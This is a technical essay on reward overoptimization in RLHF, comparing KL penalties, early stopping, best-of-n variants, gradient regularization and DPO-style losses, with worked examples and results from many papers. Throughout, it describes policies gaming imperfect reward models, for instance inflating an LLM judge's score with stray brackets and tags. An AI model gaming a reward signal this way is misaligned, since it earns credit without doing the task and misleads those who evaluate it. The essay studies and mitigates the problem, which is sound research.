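Random noise added to the gold reward can't by itself make the gold reward decline if the noise is independent of the gold reward and both are normally distributed. In that case, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real, and more optimization still helps. Since the gold reward fell, Gao and colleagues infer that the noise must break these assumptions or that the proxy has some other kind of error. One plausible kind grows as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

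Stopping near the peak leaves proxy reward uncollected, and this solver error offsets part of the objective gap that the reward model's mistakes create.

### What the KL penalty contributes

In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues added the KL penalty and varied its weight. At any given KL from the initial policy, the gold reward was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made the gold reward level off at a lower KL, an effect they compare to early stopping.

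At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward than the unpenalized runs, but no higher gold reward. The higher proxy reward makes sense because the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL, so the penalized runs had come closer to solving the stated problem.

A good result from a penalized run is therefore weak evidence that the penalty helps. The right control is a run without the penalty that stops at the same KL, and in this experiment the control would have done just as well. The penalty is still useful in practice because the run levels off by itself, so nobody has to watch it. But someone has to choose the penalty's weight, which requires the same kind of information as choosing a stopping point.

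Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. Even in their runs without a penalty, PPO's limit on each update slowed the drift from the initial policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

The KL penalty looks more useful in later experiments. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares it with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its outputs varied. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every run with the entropy bonus quickly overoptimized, while well-tuned runs with a KL penalty stayed stable. When the researchers relaxed the KL penalty, some runs overoptimized even though PPO kept each update small, so limiting each step does not replace limiting the total distance from the starting policy. These results are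 still compatible with early stopping, which also limits that distance.

A result from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is harder to reconcile with it. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano as the source of preferences and as the final judge, and they stopped every run early according to its win rate during training. Adding a KL penalty still raised the win rate against reference answers from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. It should have added nothing if it were only another way to stop early. The comparison is imperfect because they tuned the penalty's weight by grid search, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well, and they did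 not match the runs by KL. Still, the equivalence that Gao and colleagues found seems to depend on the setting, so crediting or dismissing the penalty requires comparing it with early stopping alone.

### Best-of-n as limited search

The objective in best-of-n is the proxy reward alone, so a penalty can't explain an advantage from stopping before the maximum. The exact solution is the highest-scoring answer the policy could write, and sampling a finite n answers is a limited search for it.

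Limited search nonetheless comes very close to solving a penalized problem exactly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied a variant that sets the number of samples, n, to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. When proxy scores were rescaled to a uniform distribution, the variant's KL was at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the exact solution to the KL-regularized objective with the same average proxy reward. The number of samples acts as the weight of a KL penalty, much as the length of a random walk did for eigenvectors.

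They also proved, under the same rescaling, that as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It may rise and then fall, as in the experiments with the gold reward, but it may also fall from the start, or fall and then rise. A search for the best n therefore can't settle on a false peak, if someone can measure the true reward on a sample of answers.

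Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much a tuned n can achieve. They compare best-of-n with some better policy π*. Write C for the coverage coefficient, the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers from π*, which is large if the reference policy seldom writes the answers that π* gives. Write ε for the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most about

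C/n + ε√n.

The first term is the risk of never drawing a good answer, and the second comes from the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was, so a mean squared error of ε² on typical answers can grow to nε² on the chosen ones.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at n = 159, where it is 0.19. At n = 10 and at n = 10,000 it is about 1, which guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also proved that for some reward models the actual shortfall grows like ε√n at large n. Even with n tuned, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves about √C·ε, or 0.03 in the example. Best-of-n reaches that rate only under a stricter coverage condition, which requires that π* make no answer far more likely than the reference policy does.

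Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared change in relative probability. Its exact solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example of an overrated answer with a reference probability of 1%, a KL penalty of weight 0.1 let that probability rise to 99.6%. With a χ² penalty of weight 0.1 it rises only to 10.9%. The two weights aren't on a common scale, but the difference in shape is general: the KL solution multiplies an answer's probability by an exponential function of its reward, and the χ² solution by a linear one.

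The algorithm uses n samples to approximate this solution, and its guarantee holds for all sufficiently large n. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the algorithm's accuracy leveled off. However, the best weight depends on C and ε, and a designer usually doesn't know either value.

In March 2026, Sriraman and Block defended the simpler method, best-of-n, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measured success by the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is truly better than an ordinary answer from the reference policy. They measured the reward model's error by how often it ranks a pair of answers wrongly. By these measures, best-of-n with a tuned n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative. The disagreement comes from rare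 answers with very high or very low rewards, which can dominate an average but barely affect a win rate. Sriraman and Block add that a well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the χ² method in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

They agree that a large n still leads to reward hacking, and propose a simpler fix, which is to draw N answers and return one at random from the top 1/M by reward. With M = 100 and N = 10,000, the answer is chosen at random from the 100 highest-scoring ones. Increasing N while M stays fixed only makes the estimate of the cutoff more precise, so it can't make the guarantee worse.

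Each of these methods has separate settings for two things that best-of-n controls with a single number. One setting limits how far to trust the reward model, and the other determines how much computation to use in following that limit exactly. The limit still needs tuning, but with a suitable one, more computation is safe again, as it was for least squares once the loss contained the right penalty.

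### Knowing when to stop

Outside an experiment, there is no gold reward to monitor. One alternative is to set a KL budget in advance from the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model gold rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A policy K nats from the reference can gain at most σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and picking the best of 2M normal draws gains at most about σ√(2 log 2M). The smaller limit applies, so KL beyond roughly log M adds risk without increasing the possible gain. Doubling the data raises the useful budget by only 0.7 nats, and a hundred times more data raises it by 4.6. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

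The stopping point can also change which training method looks best. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories with an online form of DPO. The reward model wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two stories, and a larger model served as the gold standard. They rated the policies with Elo scores, which are calculated from pairwise wins. One policy peaked at 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same reward model had a lower peak but scored 542 at that step. Comparing the two reward models only at step 460 would therefore have reversed their ranking by peak score.

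Other researchers look for signs of reward exploitation during training. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model whose internal representation keeps little beyond what predicts preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting policy's answers in this representation. A statistical test flags an answer as an outlier if fewer than, say, 1% of ordinary answers would lie that far away, and a rising share of outliers is a signal to stop. The test needs no gold labels during training, but it would probably miss bad answers that lie close to ordinary ones in the representation.

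*EvalStop* (2026) describes a simpler rule that stops training after several consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint. The rule mistakenly stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. But the runs were simulated, and the curves for the failing ones followed the dynamics that Gao and colleagues had measured, so the figure shows how well the rule would work if real training behaved like the simulation.

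The onset of hacking also varies between repeated runs of the same recipe, so a number of steps that was safe in one run may not be safe in another. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found this in *SimHack* for models learning to code. They used a handful of small runs to build a simulator that predicts the distribution of onset times, and used it to choose the order of training tasks. Models given tasks in the chosen orders trained for 96.6% longer before hacking began.

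### Changing the path

Choosing a better stopping point can at most recover the peak of the curve. Raising the peak requires changing the objective or the path training takes.

Ackermann and colleagues studied one such change, *reference resets*, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference for the KL penalty. If each round is solved exactly, the first round's solution is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), the second's is proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β), and the solution after i rounds is the same as for a single run with penalty weight β/i. If the objective explained the results, lowering β in a single run should work just as well.

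On a summarization task with a gold reward model, no single weight matched the resets. The win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 68.5% to 76.4% for one with 2.8 billion. In a second family of models, it rose from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smaller model and fell from 82.5% to 82.0% for the larger one. The two procedures have the same exact solution but gave different policies, so the difference must come from the solver.

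Ackermann and colleagues think that the resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes in the model's parameters hardly change the reward. They assume that true quality varies smoothly, so if two nearly identical answers get very different proxy scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy is therefore probably exploiting a mistake. In one run with resets, the size of the gradient, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error fell together within each round. They fell only after the reward had leveled off, so stopping then would have lost the benefit. The useful solver effect here comes from training for longer, unlike in early stopping.

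If flatness is the cause, optimizing for it directly should also work. *Gradient regularization* subtracts γ‖∇J‖² from the objective J, where ∇J is the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Estimating the penalty's effect requires a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters. In one setup, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

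On the instruction-following task, gradient regularization without a KL penalty reached win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes, the best result at each size. Reference resets reached 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%, which is below the ordinary KL penalty for the two larger models. Explicit gradient regularization therefore looks more reliable than the implicit form that resets provide. The theory behind it fits text only loosely, since it assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and text is discrete. The proxy can also be wrong in regions where it is flat.

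*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another approach, a filter that suppresses policy updates where the reward model is unreliable. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every kind of change, including useful ones. In a sweep of KL weights on a 1-billion-parameter model, a stronger penalty kept the policy closer to the reference, but training with the filter reached the highest peak in gold reward, at a moderate KL.

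Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the objective instead. They assume that the true rewards lie within some distance of the proxy's, and choose the policy that, in the worst case, falls least short of the best policy for those true rewards. In practice this adds a small bonus to the reward. The gold reward peaked at 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Because these are peak values, better stopping can't account for the difference. A more familiar robust method, which maximizes the worst-case reward, peaked at 0.79, so the wrong kind of caution can lower the gold reward more than overoptimization does.

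One can also correct the reward model during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model in rounds reduced overoptimization, though the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Everything so far assumes that a policy close to the reference can't do much harm. That assumption fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

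Suppose the reference policy's answers have a 1/t² chance of a proxy reward above t, and that the extreme scores are all mistakes. A second policy behaves like the reference 99% of the time and otherwise gives an answer that scores above 1,000, which the reference does one time in a million. These answers contribute at least 10 points to the second policy's average proxy reward, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.08 nats. If the threshold is instead a million, and the policy gives answers above it one time in 100,000, they still contribute at least 10 points, but the KL falls to 0.00015 nats. Other choices of threshold and frequency can make the average proxy reward arbitrarily large while the KL approaches zero and the answers remain, on average, no better than the reference policy's.

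Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such policies exist for every heavy-tailed reward distribution. Z(x) in the formula for the exact solution becomes infinite, so the KL-regularized objective has no maximum. A real language model has a finite number of possible answers, so Z(x) is finite, but the problem remains if some scores are large enough.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence. The order-2 version is the logarithm of Σ π²/π_ref, which penalizes making a very rare answer common far more than KL does. In the example it equals 4.6 nats at both thresholds, so the penalty for the trick no longer shrinks. They prove that limiting a suitable Rényi divergence also limits the reward a policy can gain from heavy tails. In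 experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, and with attacks that search for high-scoring strings of tokens, such penalties kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

An inexact solver may offer some protection here too. Answers that score above a million have a probability of one in a trillion under the reference policy, so a training run that samples a few million answers would almost certainly never produce one. Kwa and colleagues make the related point that the outcome depends on training dynamics, because the catastrophic policies are only one family among many that score well.

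The danger may also be unlikely with current reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They then searched adversarially for high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which is very little for the 13 nats of KL divergence it would add. But future rewards could have heavier tails, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards.

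### When the reward is right

If the reward is correct, the objective gap closes and stopping early has much less to offset. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) makes this precise for a softer form of best-of-n, which favors high-scoring answers but doesn't always pick the top one. When the reward model has no error, the analysis favors always taking the top answer, and softness helps only when there is error. Kwa and colleagues proved a similar result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true quality. In that case, if quality has no upper limit, the exact solution's average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

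Ackermann and colleagues trained models on grade-school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checks the final answer and its format, and the other was a score from a small language model judge, which a policy can inflate with stray brackets and tags. The table gives accuracy on test questions.

| Regularizer | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
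|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented a near-total collapse of the larger model when the judge supplied the reward. When the reward came from the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. This helps explain why several recent projects have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

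Longer training can lower accuracy even when the reward comes from a correct rule. On harder competition problems, Ackermann and colleagues sorted the test questions into five groups by the model's accuracy before training. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of unregularized training, accuracy fell in four of the five groups, including from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest questions, and rose only on the easiest, from 87.0% to 87.9%. They interpret this as the policy concentrating on easy questions to collect reward. That may be part of the explanation, but it wouldn't obviously lower accuracy in the middle groups too, so overfitting to the training questions could also contribute. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2% over the same steps.

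## Direct Preference Optimization: the trained model against the loss minimizer

PPO and best-of-n use a separate reward model, whereas Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The paper that introduced DPO justified it by proving that, under ideal conditions, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss also maximizes the KL-regularized objective. With the finite data available in practice, the minimizer can be a useless policy, and training normally stops far short of it.

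### From the closed form to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when you subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. For any policy π, write

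h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

which measures how far π has shifted from the losing response y_l toward the winning response y_w, relative to the reference policy. For π*, the difference in reward is βh. The Bradley-Terry model then puts the probability that people prefer y_w at σ(βh).

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. The DPO loss is therefore the average over all pairs of

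−log σ(βh).

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so h is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, on every pair.

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent π* and that there are enough labels to estimate how often people prefer each response. Both assumptions usually fail for language models, and the second is easier to study.

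### A single label on two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and people prefer the first 75% of the time. The reward difference is then log 3, and with β = 1 the intended policy π* gives the responses probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. With unlimited labels for this pair, the DPO loss would be lowest at exactly that policy.

Now suppose the data contain one label, and the first response won. In this example σ(βh) equals p, the policy's probability of the winner, so the loss is −log p. The loss falls until p reaches 1, so the minimizer gives the first response probability 1 and the second probability 0. Training passes the intended policy on the way to that minimizer.

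The label goes the other way a quarter of the time. The table shows the KL divergence of the trained policy from the intended one during gradient descent with step size 1 on the log-odds, log[p/(1−p)]. For β = 1, this divergence is also the shortfall on the KL-regularized objective with the true reward.

| Training | Probability of the labeled winner | Shortfall if the majority's choice won | Shortfall if it lost | Average |
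|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 step | 62% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 3 steps | 76% | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 100 steps | 99% | 0.24 | 1.32 | 0.51 |
| Exact minimizer | 100% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.56 |

On average, the exact minimizer is about four times as far from the intended policy as the untrained model is. One step of training improves on the untrained model, and three steps would be ideal if you knew that the label matched the majority. As in the least-squares example, stopping early offsets a sampling gap, but you can't tell from the loss when to stop.

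A larger β doesn't fix this. With β = 10, the intended policy is about 0.53/0.47, but the minimizer is still 1/0. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this happens whenever all the recorded labels for a pair agree, so the KL penalty stops constraining the policy where the data look most certain. More labels would help. If the first response won seven of ten comparisons, the minimizer would be 0.7/0.3. But preference data usually contain one label per pair, or at most a few, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*.

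Reward-based training has the same problem in theory. A reward model's loss on a single label has no finite optimum, and an infinite reward difference would again give the preferred response probability 1 and the other 0. Azar and colleagues think reward-based training is more robust in practice because the reward model underfits. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. If they are right, reward-based training also benefits from inexact optimization when it fits the reward model, and DPO loses this benefit by removing that stage.

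### Responses absent from the data

The loss has a second weakness, even if every label is correct, because it depends on the policy only through the ratio between the winner's probability and the loser's. Suppose the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, while a policy gives the winner a probability of one in a million and the loser one in a trillion. With β = 1, this policy's loss is about 0.000001, far below the intended policy's 0.29, even though it almost always produces some third response that was never compared with any other.

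Fisch and colleagues proved this in general for data in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately. A policy then minimizes the DPO loss if it gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response any probability above zero. The minimizers therefore include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the data. Fisch and colleagues also note that β can affect how fast training approaches such a policy but not which policies minimize the loss.

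Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a counterexample with three responses. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beat the second.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimizer of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PPO can't produce the second row, because the KL penalty is infinite for any response that has zero probability under the reference. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that every policy PPO can reach with a perfectly fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach some DPO minimizers. PPO's solution in the table is still extreme. It is better than the second row only on the third response, and it overfits the single label just as badly on the first two.

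A bad minimizer does harm only if training reaches it. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent starting from the reference would never reach the policy in the second row. Training would change only the scores of the first two responses, so the third response's score would stay at zero. In a real language model, though, responses share parameters, so changing the probability of one changes the probabilities of others.

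Fisch and colleagues studied the sharing in a bag-of-words model, which draws every word of a response independently from the same distribution. Suppose the vocabulary is "very", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first, and the only comparison is one in which "very good" beats "very bad". The word "very" occurs in both responses, so its score never changes. Training raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. While the DPO loss keeps falling, the probability of "very good" rises from 11% to 16% and then falls toward zero, because probability shifts to "good good". When "good good" reaches 90%, "very good" is down to 4.6%.

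Stopping training at the peak would avoid most of the damage here, but with many pairs, the peaks come at different times. Fisch and colleagues show that the collapse is faster when the two responses are similar, so any single stopping point is a compromise between collapse on similar pairs and underfitting on dissimilar ones.

Xu and colleagues saw a milder version in small neural networks, with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was absent from the comparisons. The reward model also gave high scores to some absent responses, but PPO ended up assigning them low probabilities. Unlike DPO, PPO samples responses from its own policy during training, so the KL penalty also applies to responses outside the data.

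### Overoptimization within one epoch

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries. They compared DPO with two other losses that depend on the same shift h: IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which uses a squared error, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss that is zero once h is large enough. They tested seven values of β for each loss and model size, giving 63 combinations, and trained each for one pass through the data (one epoch). GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the data set, and they used its verdicts in place of the gold reward.

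For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The law that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described this curve well. Runs with a wide KL budget (a small β) did best after about 25% of the epoch, and more training increased the KL divergence and lowered the win rate.

The training loss was almost no help in finding the peak. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking the pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

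The two-response example alone doesn't easily explain the early peak. The problem in that example comes from fitting the same label repeatedly, but a model a quarter of the way through its first epoch has seen each pair at most once. Some effect of training on one pair must carry over to others. One candidate is length, since models can learn from many pairs at once to write longer summaries, and the smaller models did rely on length more. But a length penalty didn't remove the overoptimization. Another candidate is drift toward responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two sequences, and under all three losses it moved probability from both sequences to others absent from the data.

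They also found that as the probability of the preferred response fell, the win rate first improved and only later got worse. Some of the fall is expected, because the reference model has usually been trained on the preferred responses, and moving away from that model tends to make them less likely.

Larger models overoptimized less. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and got worse almost immediately. With IPO, the largest model overoptimized little or not at all over the whole epoch, which suggests that changing the loss can partly replace early stopping.

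### Early stopping or a better loss

In *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post from about 2024, Cho suspects that DPO "isn't what people claim it is". He thinks its success may owe little to the derivation and a lot to luck, stochasticity and hyperparameter tuning, including early stopping.

Cho's argument uses a simplified DPO with a hinge loss, which is zero as soon as the policy favors the winner at least as strongly as the reference does. Training starts from the reference, so this loss is zero on every pair and the policy never changes. The original loss starts at 0.69, not close to zero as he thinks, and its gradient with respect to h starts at half its maximum size, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to DPO as people use it. The experiments of Rafailov and colleagues support his suspicion better. Their results depended heavily on β and on the stopping point, and hardly at all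 on how low the loss was, though the experiments don't separate out the effects of luck or stochasticity.

If early stopping compensates for a faulty loss, a better loss should make it less necessary. IPO is one attempt. Azar and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with

(h − 1/(2β))²,

so that each label pulls h toward a finite value. In the two-response example with β = 1, one label for the first response gives a minimizer of 62%, exactly where a single gradient step on the DPO loss ends up. They tested both losses on three responses and three comparisons and trained for 18,000 steps. DPO converged to a single response for every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when β was larger.

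IPO achieves this by also changing the intended policy, which maximizes the probability of winning a comparison instead of the Bradley-Terry reward. With unlimited labels and β = 1, it would give the first response 56% in the example instead of 75%. Lowering β to 0.23 restores the 75%, but then a single label gives it 90%. IPO also constrains only the gap between winner and loser, so it doesn't stop probability from moving to responses outside the data.

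Fisch and colleagues propose *reward distillation*, which trains an ordinary reward model first and then fits the policy to it by minimizing

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh)²,

where h now compares y₁ with y₂. If the reward model gives a difference of log 3, the minimizer in the example is the intended 0.75/0.25. They proved that with the true reward and data covering every possible pair of responses, the minimizer also maximizes the KL-regularized objective. But the reward difference is finite only because the reward model has not been fitted perfectly to its own single label. Distillation therefore restores the useful inexactness that Azar and colleagues found in reward-based training, in a place where it is easier to control.

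Another of their proposals is fully explicit. It adds γ KL(π_ref‖π) to the DPO loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The order of the two policies matters. This version of the KL divergence becomes infinite if the policy drops any response that the reference gives, so it rules out minimizers that abandon the data. In the two-response example, the labeled winner ends up with a probability of

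(1 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

With γ = 1 this is 75%, and with γ = 3 it is 62.5%, almost the same as after one gradient step. A designer still has to choose γ, just as they would a stopping point.

To test these losses, Fisch and colleagues built training sets of 30,000 comparisons between summaries, in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. They used a validation set to select models during training, so DPO and IPO already had some of the benefit of early stopping. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO when the data were unbiased, and significantly better when the data were biased by length, especially with the added KL penalty. This suggests that on clean data, choosing a good checkpoint provides much of the benefit of the repaired losses. It helps less against a bias that many pairs share, probably because the model learns the bias along with everything else.

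### EXO and the case for more exact optimization

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. They think that DPO does badly because it approximates the KL-regularized objective poorly, and that a more exact method will do better.

Maximizing that objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*). Ji and colleagues proved that a general version of DPO, which compares many responses at once, minimizes the forward KL, KL(π*‖π). Both divergences are zero when π = π*, so the choice between them matters only if the policy can't represent π*. Ji and colleagues argue that language models generally can't, because they generate text one token at a time.

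Suppose responses have two words, and π* gives "A A" and "B B" a probability of 49% each and "A B" and "B A" 1% each. A policy that chooses the two words independently can't match this. The forward KL is lowest when each word is A half the time, which makes half of all responses bad ones ("A B" or "B A"). The reverse KL is lowest when the policy concentrates on one good response, say "A A" at about 95%. This policy produces a bad response only about 5% of the time, but it almost never produces "B B", which is just as good as "A A".

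Their method, EXO (efficient exact optimization), estimates the reverse KL from K responses sampled from the starting policy. As K grows, the direction of its gradient approaches that of the KL-regularized objective's gradient. EXO can also train directly on preference pairs, with K = 2. Ji and colleagues tested both forms on summaries and dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated each method's output above the response that people preferred in the data set.

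| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained on pairs | 30.5% | 37.0% |
| EXO, trained on pairs | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| DPO, with a reward model | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| EXO, with a reward model | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| PPO | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Best of 128 samples | 60.0% | 63.0% |

GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per method, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. EXO's 24.5-point lead over DPO on summaries is far too large to be chance, but the 3-point lead over PPO that EXO had when trained on pairs could easily be chance.

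The comparison with DPO has other weaknesses. Ji and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for both methods and supported this choice with a sweep of EXO's settings, so DPO might have done better with a different β. They trained both methods for one epoch, although Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO can peak well before that. When training on pairs, they smoothed the labels only for EXO, treating the winner as preferred with probability 99.9% instead of 100%. This gives EXO a finite minimizer, which DPO lacks. The smoothing is so slight that it probably explains little of the gap, but running DPO with the same smoothing would test this.

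Their most relevant evidence comes from a simpler task, in which a model had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Increasing K from 4 to 8 brings each method closer to its own ideal. EXO's trade-off between reward and KL changed little, which suggests it was converging, while DPO's got worse. More exact optimization therefore hurt DPO, which uses the wrong divergence, but not EXO, which uses the right one. In the terms used for the other cases, EXO corrects the objective, which removes the reason to optimize it only approximately.

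EXO doesn't remove errors in the reward model. In a sweep on the dialogue task, lowering one of EXO's two regularization settings below 0.5 raised the win rate according to the reward model but lowered it according to GPT-4. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimization remains.

Xu and colleagues provide some independent support for the broader claim, though they didn't test EXO. They tuned PPO carefully, using larger batches and a slowly updated reference policy among other changes, and it beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to competitive programming. This fits the view that optimizing the KL-regularized objective more directly gives better results, but it could also reflect the effort they put into PPO. Only a comparison that tunes every DPO variant equally can distinguish these explanations.

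### When DPO and reward-based training coincide

Several proofs establish when DPO and reward-based training have the same exact solution. Azar and colleagues showed that people's preferences don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model. The solutions match as long as the reward model's loss has a finite minimizer and the policy can represent any distribution over responses. The first condition fails when there is only a single label, and real language models don't meet the second.

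Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, studied DPO when training can reach only a limited set of policies. Each policy corresponds to one implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), so a limited set of policies can express only a limited set of rewards. DPO picks the expressible reward that best matches people's preferences on the compared pairs, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. If the true reward is expressible, DPO finds the same policy as reward-based training. Otherwise, it can fail even with unlimited, correct data.

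In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely, and the average reward is 2. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. DPO raises θ to favor the first over the third, which also lowers the probability of the second, the best of the three. With β = 10, θ ends up near 0.1 and the average reward falls to 1.97. Directly maximizing the KL-regularized objective instead lowers θ to about −0.05 and raises the average reward to 2.02. If people compared all three pairs equally often, DPO would also lower θ, to about −0.04.

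This example has no sampling gap because the data are unlimited. Stopping DPO early limits the damage, but the policy is best before any training. Gopalan and colleagues instead add auxiliary variables to the loss, which let it match rewards that the policy alone can't express. They report that this method consistently aligned language models with held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different condition, that the two methods are equivalent if and only if, for every pair in the data, the exact solution π* gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favors the rejected response. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response 10% and the other 90%, and people prefer the first 75% of the time.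 With β = 1, π* gives the preferred response only 25%.

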